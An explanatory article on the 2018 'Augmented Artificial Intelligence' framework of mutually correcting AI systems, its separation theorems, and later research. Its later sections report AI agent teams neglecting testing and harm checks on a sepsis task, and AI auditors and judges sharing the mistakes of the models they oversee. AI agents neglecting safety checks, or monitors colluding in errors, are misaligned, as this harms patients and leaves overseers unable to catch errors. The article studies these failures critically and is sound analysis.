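# Augmented Artificial Intelligence: Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin's 2018 framework for AI systems that correct one another

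## What the 2018 paper proposes and why

Augmented artificial intelligence is a scheme for correcting AI systems already in use, without retraining them. The mathematicians Alexander Gorban, Bogdan Grechuk and Ivan Tyukin proposed it in February 2018. It combines a design for groups of AI systems that correct and train one another with a set of geometric theorems. The theorems explain why a small add-on can usually distinguish a single mistake from a great many correct answers, provided the data are rich enough.

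The group's usual example is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks the people in each frame of street video. Suppose that it also marks a lamp post. The ordinary remedy is to add the frame, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain the network. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), who used a pedestrian network as their test case in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, explained why this may be impractical. Retraining needs computing power, time and access to training data, and whoever runs the detector may be short of all three. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) warn in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* that retraining can also introduce new mistakes and damage existing skills. For example, the new network may miss people whom the old one found. Gorban and Tyukin note in *Blessing of dimensionality*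 (2018) that nothing guarantees the retrained system will outperform the old one.

The group calls a system in this position a *legacy AI system*, meaning one that is already built and in use and that its operators would rather not retrain. The term applies however old the system is, so even a detector that went into service last week can qualify.

*Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) proposes leaving the detector unchanged and adding a small *corrector* to it. A corrector recognises a known kind of error from the system's signals and changes the decision in those cases. Because one detector's corrections may be useful to another, the paper places AI systems in *communities*, whose members share out tasks, label new data and learn from one another. Members can pass on skills without retraining, using a method developed in *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial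 Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018). A *manager* sends each task to suitable members. An *ultimate auditor*, which can be a human inspector, a special AI or real-world consequences, checks the community's labels from outside. Engineers may occasionally retrain a member so that it absorbs its correctors' knowledge and no longer needs the correctors, a process the paper calls *interiorisation*.

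### Authors and versions

All three authors worked in the mathematics department of the University of Leicester. Gorban spent years at the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences before taking a chair in applied mathematics at Leicester in 2004. He died on 21 September 2025. Tyukin later moved to King's College London and kept working on correctors. His later work includes *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024), written with Tyukina and other colleagues.

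The 2018 paper appeared as a preprint, a text made public before any journal has reviewed it. Its three versions are dated 6 February, 28 February and 24 March. The mathematics then went into a journal article, *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, with two more authors, A. Golubkov and Evgeny Mirkes. *Information Sciences* received the manuscript on 25 May 2018 and accepted it on 22 July. The article contains the main theorems, and Gorban and colleagues state in it that they had "announced" some of the results in the preprint. For the mutual correction of AI systems in networks, and for interiorisation, they simply cite the preprint. The community scheme itself appears never to have had a journal version, so referees reviewed the mathematics but apparently not the scheme, which has not been revised since the March preprint.

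### The argument

Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin start from the fact that every AI system makes errors, many of them "non-human" errors that no person would make. Gorban and colleagues had given two examples from image recognition in 2016. A change too slight for the eye to notice can make a network label a picture differently, and a network can identify a familiar object in a picture that looks to people like nothing at all. The 2018 journal article uses a more public but weaker example, citing press reports that 98% of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition matches and 91% of South Wales Police's were false. Gorban and colleagues also report the objection that these figures probably rest on a misunderstanding of the statistics.

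Large AI systems are expensive to rebuild, and according to the 2018 preprint, reconfiguring one while it runs can even be dangerous. Gorban had made a related point about scale in an August 2017 University of Leicester press release, *New theorems could help robots to correct errors on-the-fly*. He said that AI systems run in multiple versions on millions of computers and gadgets, in networks where they interact. He also said that people learn from a mistake at once and do not repeat it ("at least, the best of us"), and he wanted to give machines the same ability.

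The last premise is about customers and seems to come from experience. *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data through Pruning*, an earlier paper by Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, aimed at more transparent machines. It described how to remove every element and signal a trained network could do without, then extract explicit knowledge from what remained. According to the 2018 preprint, customers wanted "one button solutions" rather than this knowledge.

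Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin conclude from these premises that AI systems should share knowledge with one another with as little human participation as possible. In the abstract, they hope that corrections might avoid "direct human expertise". In the journal article, they write more bluntly that the process "should exclude human expertise as far as it is possible".

The premises are not equally strong. The claim that all AI systems make errors is safe enough. Whether retraining takes too many resources depends on the system and on who runs it, and in 2016 the group claimed only that the resources "are not always available". The remark about customers rests on the authors' own dealings with them, and it supports less than they conclude from it, since a customer who does not want to operate the machinery may still want a person to answer for what it does. The point about non-human errors can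 also support human correction, because a person is well placed to notice a failure that no person would make, while a second network that learned from similar pictures may fail in the same way.

The preprint closes with a much bigger claim, that this technology is "necessary" if AI is to avoid a collapse of inflated expectations. (The phrase echoes the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, in which disillusionment follows a peak of inflated expectations.) This is a forecast about an industry, and geometry cannot establish it. Theorems can show that one way of fixing errors takes few resources under certain conditions, but not that no other way would work. The 2016 paper lists several alternatives: pooling the answers of many classifiers, enlarging the training data, and making a network's internal signals vary smoothly with its input. Gorban and colleagues set these aside because none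 of them guarantees error-free behaviour, but correctors don't guarantee it either.

### Engelbart's title, turned round

The 2018 paper borrows its title from *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework*, a report to the US Air Force's research office from October 1962. Its author was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for the computer mouse. Engelbart (1962) opens by introducing a project that looked systematically for new ways to raise "the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being". The 2018 abstract repeats that sentence almost word for word, but its subject is "the individual AI" and the improvement comes from "communities of AIs".

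*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) explained augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as his needs require, and solve it, with machines as tools. The 2018 framework can fairly be summarised as replacing the person with an AI system and the tools with other AI systems. People keep a peripheral role as users and possibly as auditors.

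The phrase "initial summary report" also comes from Engelbart's sentence, and it fits the 2018 preprint. The preprint sketches a design for the community and then turns to mathematics, which takes up its longest part. The theorems cover correctors but not the community, which the preprint supports with description and argument. It contains no experiment of its own. Evidence that correctors work in practice comes from the group's other papers, which report trials on video with industrial partners such as the chip designer ARM.

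### Errors as points in space

A *classifier* is a program that sorts its inputs into classes, such as "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian". It first turns each input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or how strongly each unit inside a neural network responds to the picture. The list of numbers for one input is its *feature vector*, and the length of the list is the *dimension* of the data. In the 2016 paper, the list can mix a system's inputs, internal signals and outputs, so that one vector represents the state of the whole system as it made one decision.

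If the list has only two numbers, each decision can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first number giving its position from left to right and the second its height. Suppose there are a few hundred blue dots for correct decisions and one red dot for the lamp post. If the red dot lies at the outer edge of the group, a straight line may separate it from every blue dot, which is called *linear separation*. If the red dot is deep inside the group, no straight line can separate it, because there will always be blue dots on its side of the line.

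Three numbers turn the sheet into a room and the line into a flat plane. For longer lists nobody can draw the picture, but the arithmetic does not change. Give each of the n features a weight and add up the results to get a score:

l(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

All the points whose score equals some fixed number t form a *hyperplane*, which is a line when n is 2 and a plane when n is 3. Gorban and colleagues call a point x linearly separable from a set Y if some choice of weights gives x a higher score than every point of Y. The simplest kind of corrector computes this one score for each new decision. If the score is above t, the decision resembles the known error, and the corrector changes it. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the corrector as a classifier with two classes, "error" and "normal operation".

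### The two older ideas

On a sheet of paper, the prospects look poor because most dots have neighbours on every side. They are much better in high dimensions, and this is the first of two older ideas that the 2018 preprint combines. Richard Bellman wrote of a "curse" of dimensionality in 1957, when he found that the available methods could not cope with optimisation problems with many variables. Some decades later, others began to speak of a *blessing of dimensionality* for the tasks that get easier as dimensions increase.

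Points spread evenly inside a ball show where the blessing of dimensionality comes from. In n dimensions, the share of points in the outer tenth of the ball's radius is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 19% for a disc, where n is 2, and 99.5% when n is 50, so in 50 dimensions nearly every point lies close to the surface. A hyperplane that cuts off the region around one such point removes only a tiny part of the ball's volume, and other points rarely fall in that part. Gorban and colleagues calculated in 2016 that, in 50 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a random point from a billion others with a probability of about 0.996. Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so much of the group's later mathematics deals with other distributions.

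David Donoho and Jared Tanner had described this kind of separation in 2009, for data that follow the bell curve, and counted it among the "surprises" of high dimension. The Leicester group added that engineers can find a suitable hyperplane without trial and error. *Fisher's discriminant*, a classical formula based on averages and covariances, gives one in a single calculation, so a correction can be made quickly.

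The idea of a community comes from another line of work. In 1991 two teams independently proposed dividing a problem among several small networks instead of giving it all to one large one. Gorban belonged to the team in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. In *Internal conflicts in neural networks*, a companion paper to the 1991 work, Gilev, Gorban and Mirkes (1992) arranged small expert networks in a hierarchy, gave them fast parallel learning algorithms, and tested the result on two tasks, one of which concerned the election of the US president. The other team, in North America, became far better known. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) had each network learn to handle its own subset of the training cases. Their procedure divided the task of telling vowels apart into subtasks, each of which a very simple network could solve.

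Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin keep the name *local expert* for a member of the community that is good at some of the problems, but they apply it to a wider range of systems. The experts of 1991 were small networks that a single learning procedure could train side by side on examples with known answers. The members of a 2018 community may be large systems of different kinds that are already in service and still receive data that nobody has labelled. When two of them disagree about an unlabelled case, the community needs a rule for deciding which one to believe.

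## How the community answers, labels and checks its work

In the 2018 scheme, the more confident expert decides. That makes sense only if each expert has high confidence on the problems it handles well and low confidence on the rest, so the community begins with supervised training to produce this pattern.

### Owners and non-owners

The training material is a *problem-book*, a collection of labelled samples that keeps growing and changing. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin explain the scheme for problems with two classes. Each expert produces two numbers, out1 and out2. It chooses class 1 if out1 is at least as large as out2, and class 2 otherwise. On a graph with out1 on one axis and out2 on the other, the diagonal marks the points where the two numbers are equal and the expert has no preference. An expert's *self-confidence* is the distance of its answer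 from that diagonal:

s = |out1 − out2| / √2

Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) give a self-confidence of about 0.57, and outputs of (0.5, 0.5) give zero.

The *owner* of a labelled sample is the expert whose answer is correct and most confident. Training aims to make the owner both right and confident, while the other experts only have to avoid large mistakes. To do this, the paper uses two error functions, which are penalties that training is meant to reduce.

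A simple version might work as follows. Let d be the self-confidence with a sign, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The owner's penalty is max(0, 0.5 − d), so even a correct answer costs something if it is lukewarm. A non-owner's penalty is max(0, −0.2 − d), which stays at zero until the expert is wrong by more than 0.2. (The values 0.5 and 0.2 are only for illustration.)

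The result should be a division of labour. A detector that specialises in night scenes doesn't have to be good at daylight scenes, as long as its daylight answers stay near the diagonal and don't override the daylight specialist's. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin also want experts to make no large mistakes on "all other examples they never met before". But training can enforce this only on samples in the problem-book, so it doesn't guarantee that an expert's answers will stay near the diagonal on new kinds of examples.

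### Choosing an answer

Suppose that expert A outputs (0.9, 0.1), favouring class 1, while B outputs (0.4, 0.6) and C outputs (0.3, 0.7), both favouring class 2. Their self-confidences are about 0.57, 0.14 and 0.28. Under the paper's basic rule, the community gives the most confident expert's answer, which here is class 1. The paper also suggests a vote among the k most confident experts, optionally weighted by confidence, because a vote may be more stable.

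| Rule | For class 1 | For class 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident expert wins | A | none | class 1 |
| Simple vote, k = 2 | A | C | tie |
| Simple vote, k = 3 | A | B, C | class 2 |
| Vote weighted by confidence, k = 3 | 0.57 | 0.42 | class 1 |

The same three experts can therefore produce either answer or none. The paper does not say how to choose k or the weights.

If every expert votes with a weight equal to its self-confidence, the weighted vote amounts to averaging the outputs. Here the averages are 0.53 for class 1 and 0.47 for class 2. Averaging takes account of how strongly A disagrees with the others, but A can lose even when it is the most confident expert. If A had output (0.75, 0.25), for example, its confidence of 0.35 would have lost to the combined 0.42 of B and C.

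Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, compared closely related rules on questions about images. They had each model answer every question ten extra times and treated a model as confident if its answers varied little. The rules were to take the most confident model's answer, hold a simple majority vote, or average the models' distributions of answers. The table shows the average accuracy for groups of two or more models.

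| Models | Average single model | Most confident | Majority vote | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.3% | 78.5% | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Large | 88.4% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Commercial | 71.0% | 71.6% | 74.0% | 79.7% |

Averaging performed best in all three groups. The paper's basic rule nearly matched it among small models but was barely better than an average single model in the other two groups. The rule also became less reliable as groups grew. Among small models, Yu and colleagues found that the winner's uncertainty was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 66% of the time in groups of two, but only 52% of the time in groups of eight, where chance would give 50%. This is probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a model that is confidently wrong.

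Psychologists have studied the same rule in people. Koriat (2012) proposed "maximum-confidence slating", which pairs people who answer separately and takes the more confident person's answer each time. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) found that people were more confident in the answer most people gave, whether or not it was correct. The rule beat the better member of a pair on questions that most people got right, but made answers worse on questions that most people got wrong.

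### Comparing one expert's confidence with another's

For the most-confident rule to work, experts must be surer when they are right. A given confidence level must also mean roughly the same thing for all of them, because the rule compares confidence across experts.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80%. In a community with a better calibrated model, Flash-Lite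 would probably become the owner of many questions it gets wrong.

A model's confidence estimates can be far too high and still help to rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine, or 10%. Still, in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Such estimates could help to choose which problems to give this model, but not to choose between it and a model that gives lower estimates.

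*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study of six models, found stated confidence less reliable. In five of the models, it was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so a high figure was mainly a sign of which model had answered.

One remedy is to compare an expert's confidence in an answer with its confidence in its past answers. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), researchers passed questions along a chain of models. Each of the first two models passed on a fixed share of its answers, the ones it was least confident in, rather than all models using the same confidence threshold. A community could rank each expert's answers in a similar way. It would also need to know how accurate each expert is, because even an inaccurate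 expert is more confident in some answers than in others.

This evidence about language models is indirect, because their confidence was taken from percentages in generated text, not from distances to the diagonal, and they were not trained as owners and non-owners. Such training might make their confidence easier to compare, but Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin do not test this.

### What happens to a wrong label

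After supervised training, the community moves on to unlabelled data. It can no longer check which expert is correct, so the most confident expert becomes the sample's owner. The owner's answer, or the vote of several owners, becomes the sample's label, and the other experts learn from it. If the label is right, they gain a skill without any human effort. The community then alternates between solving and learning, which should let it adapt to gradual changes such as the seasons.

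Suppose that A is wrong and the true answer is class 2. The community records class 1, so A's mistake counts as a success. Under the illustrative penalties above, B receives no penalty because its disagreement is mild, but C receives a penalty of 0.08 for its correct answer. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin prefer not to retrain members at this point, and instead give a corrector to each one that disagrees with the accepted label. B and C would then receive correctors that turn their right answers into wrong ones. When a similar sample arrives, all three experts choose class 1, so no voting rule can give the right answer, although a simple vote would have done so before this round. The disagreement that might have alerted someone to the error is also gone.

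He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a similar loop in which one language model answers a question many times and learns from its own majority answer. If p is the share of its answers that match the majority, then in the idealised case each round changes the odds as follows:

new odds = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

In the formula, β limits how far the model can move in one round. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct, so if each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, a 60% majority grows to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, even if it is wrong. Real training moves the model in the same direction, but only part of the way each round.

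In their experiments with a small model and mathematics problems, this training at first worked as well as training on the true answers. Then the model's answers kept becoming more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings only delayed this collapse until about 1,000 training steps. He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether or not it was correct.

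The danger is greatest on hard problems, because the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Hiding the wrong labels from the model stabilised training in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), but this requires someone who knows which labels are wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training also became more stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier version of the model. A community could freeze its labelling experts in the same way, though it would then lose some of the adaptability the cycle is meant to provide.

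### Different experts, same mistakes

If the systems in a community fail on different samples, a vote among them should work better than a vote among several answers from one model, which vary little.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas chance would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

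Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.39, that is about 2.2. The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine members were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions that divided them.

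Mixing strong and weak experts makes a panel more independent but can reduce its accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those first three models together.

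Detectors that different firms built for different streets may start out more varied than these language models. But each round of the community's cycle trains its members on the same labels, which tends to make them more alike.

### The manager

The *manager* assigns each problem to only some of the experts, choosing them by what worked before, as a recommender system does when it suggests films to viewers. Gorban's team tried something similar in 1991, with a form of neural memory that calculated each expert's "affinity" for a problem. In the 2018 version, the manager sends each problem to more experts than it needs to, for reliability. It also makes some assignments at random, so that experts get practice outside their usual area and the pool of candidates grows.

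Viewers know whether they enjoyed a film, so a film recommender's success can be checked with them. For unlabelled data, the manager may have only the community's own labels to judge success by. In that case, it would count A's wrong answer as a success and send A more samples of the same kind. Adding experts does not solve this if A remains the most confident.

Many large language models now use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, and training adjusts the router and subnetworks together. The manager in the 2018 framework would instead choose between complete systems, possibly built separately by different people, and could not adjust their internal workings.

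### The ultimate auditor

The *ultimate auditor* corrects collective errors and introduces changes too large for gradual adaptation. The paper puts real-world consequences first among the possible auditors, ahead of a human inspector or a special AI "with additional skills".

Consequences are valuable because they do not depend on what the experts agree about, but they reveal only some errors. A pedestrian detector that misses someone may cause an accident, but if it mistakes a lamp post for a person, perhaps nobody will ever notice. Programs and mathematical proofs are easier to check because a computer can run the program or verify the proof, and there is no equivalent check for a street scene. He and colleagues found early signs that learning from these computer checks avoids the collapse.

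An AI auditor could keep up with the community but may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The auditor therefore needs to make different mistakes from the community, as well as have additional skills.

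Members can also check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both with the data available, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

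The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 for the other two. But on a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

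Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 points over an ordinary team, but the effect was uneven on two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised the share by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

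Unlike the 2018 classifiers, these agents divide one job into parts, follow written instructions, and can leave a problem to another agent. The classifiers all answer the same question and have no wider job to neglect, so the numbers do not apply to them. The finding is more relevant to whoever runs the community. The 2018 scheme lists several possible auditors without making any of them responsible, so each operator could assume that another check will catch the error.

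### How much human checking is enough

Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin allow a human auditor but want as little human involvement as possible, for reasons of speed, scale and cost. The paper calls for immediate correction of mistakes, and a single camera recording 25 frames a second produces more than two million frames a day, too many for anyone to label by hand.

People can do a basic audit of the community's labels with little work by checking a random sample instead of labelling everything themselves. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If 1% are wrong, a sample of 300 gives about the same chance. These sample sizes hardly change whether the community has produced a hundred thousand labels or a billion. However, the people checking can make mistakes too, and catching rare but deadly errors would require a larger or better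 targeted sample.

The sample that people check must include labels on which the experts agree. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on about 9% of those. An audit of only the disputed cases would have missed all of these errors.

The paper leaves such choices open. Its main diagram of the community's learning cycle omits the manager and the auditor, as Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin acknowledge, and no rule says when an audit should happen or which labels it should cover. The paper also doesn't explain how to undo the effects of a bad label. Corrections are meant to be reversible, but an auditor who discovers A's mistake a month later would also have to find the correctors that B and C received because of it, and the scheme includes no record linking those correctors to the mistake.

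## How to correct one error without retraining

Suppose an auditor finds that the detector has marked a lamp post as a person. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* requires the corrector for such an error to be simple, leave the system's existing skills intact, learn in one pass through the data, and allow later corrections that do not undo earlier ones. A single hyperplane can meet all four requirements if the data have enough dimensions.

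### Building the corrector

The engineer starts with one feature vector for each recorded decision. One vector comes from the lamp post error, and the rest come from correct decisions. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Subtract the mean of all the vectors from each one, so that the centre of the data is at zero.
2. Drop the directions in which the data hardly vary. Principal component analysis, a standard method for ranking directions by how much the data vary along them, shows which these are.
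3. Whiten the data, which means rescaling the remaining directions so that the data vary equally in all of them.
4. Choose a number α between 0 and 1. Let x be the error's vector and y the vector of a new input, and write (x, y) for the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Flag the new input if (x, y) is greater than α(x, x).
5. Change the decision for flagged inputs, in this case from "person" to "not a person".

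Features come in different units, so without whitening, a brightness value that runs from 0 to 255 would outweigh a probability that runs from 0 to 1. Whitening divides by the spread in each direction, so directions with almost no spread have to be removed first. Otherwise, dividing by a number close to zero would amplify their noise.

Suppose the lamp post's whitened vector x is (3, −2, 1, 2). Then (x, x) is 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 18, and with α = 0.8 the threshold is 14.4. A new input at (2, −2, 1, 3) scores 6 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 17, which is above the threshold, so the corrector changes the detector's decision. An input at (3, 1, 0, −1) scores only 5, so the corrector leaves the decision unchanged.

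This is Fisher's discriminant in a convenient form. In the original coordinates, the weights are S⁻¹(x − m), where m is the mean and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of features varies together. Both are averages, so one pass through the data is enough to calculate them. *Blessing of dimensionality* compares Fisher's discriminant with support vector machines, which search for the best hyperplane. The computation for Fisher's discriminant grows in proportion to the number of data points, while the worst-case estimate for support vector machines grows with the cube of that number.

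The hyperplane may also put a few correct answers on the error's side. Gorban and colleagues showed in 2016 that in n dimensions, a second hyperplane at right angles to the first can almost always separate up to n − 1 of them from the error. The corrector then acts only when an input is on the error's side of both hyperplanes. The right angle makes the separation more robust. Two hyperplanes that meet at a very sharp angle can separate any point from the rest of any finite set, but a slight change in the weights may undo the separation.

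### Many errors

The simplest way to handle a second error is to add a second corrector. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* treats the detector and its first corrector as a new legacy system, which can receive its own corrector, and repeating this step builds a cascade. To protect earlier corrections, the engineer can include the corrected cases among the correct answers when building the next corrector. The newest corrector is easy to remove, but removing an early one is riskier because the engineer built the later ones around a system that included it.

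Adding a corrector for every error would soon produce a long cascade, so the paper recommends grouping similar errors and building one corrector for each group. The hyperplane is then oriented toward the group's average instead of a single error. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are, as a theorem in *Blessing of dimensionality* shows for points spread evenly in a ball of radius 1.

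If m errors near the ball's surface are unrelated, their vectors are nearly at right angles, and a hyperplane that cuts them all off can be no more than about 1/√m from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane for four unrelated errors cuts off at most about 3 ten-millionths of the ball. For 25, the limit rises to 6.5%, which could include a great many correct answers. But if each pair of the 25 has an inner product of 0.5, the hyperplane can stay about 0.72 from the centre and cut off less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the ball.

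### Why one error stands apart

When α = 1, the corrector for an error x wrongly flags a correct answer y if (x, y) is at least (x, x). This happens when x lies in the ball whose diameter is the line segment from the centre of the data to y. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* calls this ball an *excluded volume*, because x must lie outside it for the corrector to leave y unflagged.

If all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, no excluded volume has a radius above ½, so each fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the ball. In two dimensions that is a quarter of the disc, and the excluded volumes of a few correct answers can cover most of the places where an error might be. In 100 dimensions it is less than 10⁻³⁰ of the ball, so even billions of excluded volumes leave almost all of it free.

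The paper also gives a bound for separating every point from all the others. Suppose that M points are spread evenly and independently in the ball, and choose a distance r between 0 and 1. A point's hyperplane, placed at distance r from the centre, can fail in two ways. The point may be closer to the centre than r, which has probability rⁿ. Or another point may lie beyond the hyperplane, in the cap that it cuts off. That cap has no more volume than half a ball of radius ρ, where ρ² = 1 − r², so the probability is at most 0.5ρⁿ. Adding up all the possible failures, the probability that every point is separable is at least

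1 − M·rⁿ − 0.5·M(M − 1)·ρⁿ

For 100 dimensions, the paper states that 2.7 million points are all separable with a probability above 0.99. The formula gives a much stronger bound: with r = 0.75, its two failure terms are about 0.9 and 4.1 in a million, so the total chance of failure is at most about 5 in a million. With 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, however, the formula gives no information about the real probability, because its lower bound is negative for every r. Keeping the first term below 1 requires an r of about 0.5 or less, which makes the second term more than 100,000.

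Gorban and colleagues simulated low-dimensional cases by drawing 10,000 artificial points at a time and counting how many the simple rule with α = 1 could separate from all the rest. They repeated this 50 times for each setting, and the table shows the median share of points separated.

| Dimensions | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 0.1% | 1.5% | 16% | 77% | 98% |
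| Evenly filled cube | 0.04% | 1.1% | 27% | 95% | 99.9% |

Even at 30 dimensions, about 180 of the 10,000 Gaussian points were not separable. One therefore couldn't claim that every point was separable, but an engineer with one error to correct would still have about a 98% chance of success.

### Data that do not fill a ball

Real data are rarely so regular. Donoho and Tanner noticed in 2009 that applications often did not seem to require a Gaussian distribution, and asked which other distributions behave like it. The main new theorem in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* is an answer to that question.

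Its condition is called *smeared absolute continuity*. Roughly, a region with an exponentially small volume must not have a large probability. More exactly, there must be constants A > 0, B between 0 and 1, and C > 0, independent of the number of points and dimensions, that satisfy the following requirement. For any convex region (one without dents or holes) whose volume is at most Aⁿ times that of the ball, the next point must land inside the ball but outside the region with a probability of at least 1 − CBⁿ, wherever the other points are.

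The proof uses the fact that a point can fail to be separable from the others only if it lies within their convex hull, the shape of a tight wrapping around them. In high dimensions, the hull of even exponentially many points in a ball fills only a tiny share of the ball's volume. The condition makes a point unlikely to land in that hull.

The phrase "wherever the other points are" removes a standard assumption of machine learning theory, that data points are independent and come from the same distribution. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin thank Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1991 paper on local experts, for remarking that real data flows are far from this ideal. In video from a street camera, for example, each frame resembles the last and the scene changes at dusk. Under the new condition, points can depend on one another and come from different distributions, as long as each keeps enough randomness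 of its own.

The theorem is only a partial answer to Donoho and Tanner, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. Random corners of a cube violate the condition because half of them lie on a single face, which has zero volume. Yet a hyperplane can separate any corner from all the others.

Because the theorem is so general, it also covers few points unless the dimension is high. In n dimensions it allows at most abⁿ points, where b cannot exceed 1.05 and a cannot exceed the permitted chance of failure divided by 2C. With C = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, a is at most 0.005. In 100 dimensions the limit is 0.005 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 0.66, which is less than one point. Even in the best case, it takes about 400 dimensions to reach a million points. The theorem also shows only that a separating hyperplane exists, not that Fisher's formula will find it.

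The paper has separate results for Fisher's discriminant. One covers log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve, but the permitted number of points grows exponentially with √n rather than n. Another covers points in arbitrary clusters, provided that each point has been shifted at random.

### Sharper limits

Several of these theorems prove that suitable constants exist without giving their values, so an engineer cannot use them to check a particular data set. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, gave explicit limits for many distributions and showed that some are the best possible. The table gives the number of independent points that Fisher's discriminant can separate from one another with 99% probability when α = 1.

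| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Evenly filled cube | 11,578 | 1.3 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gaussian | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Multivariate exponential | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

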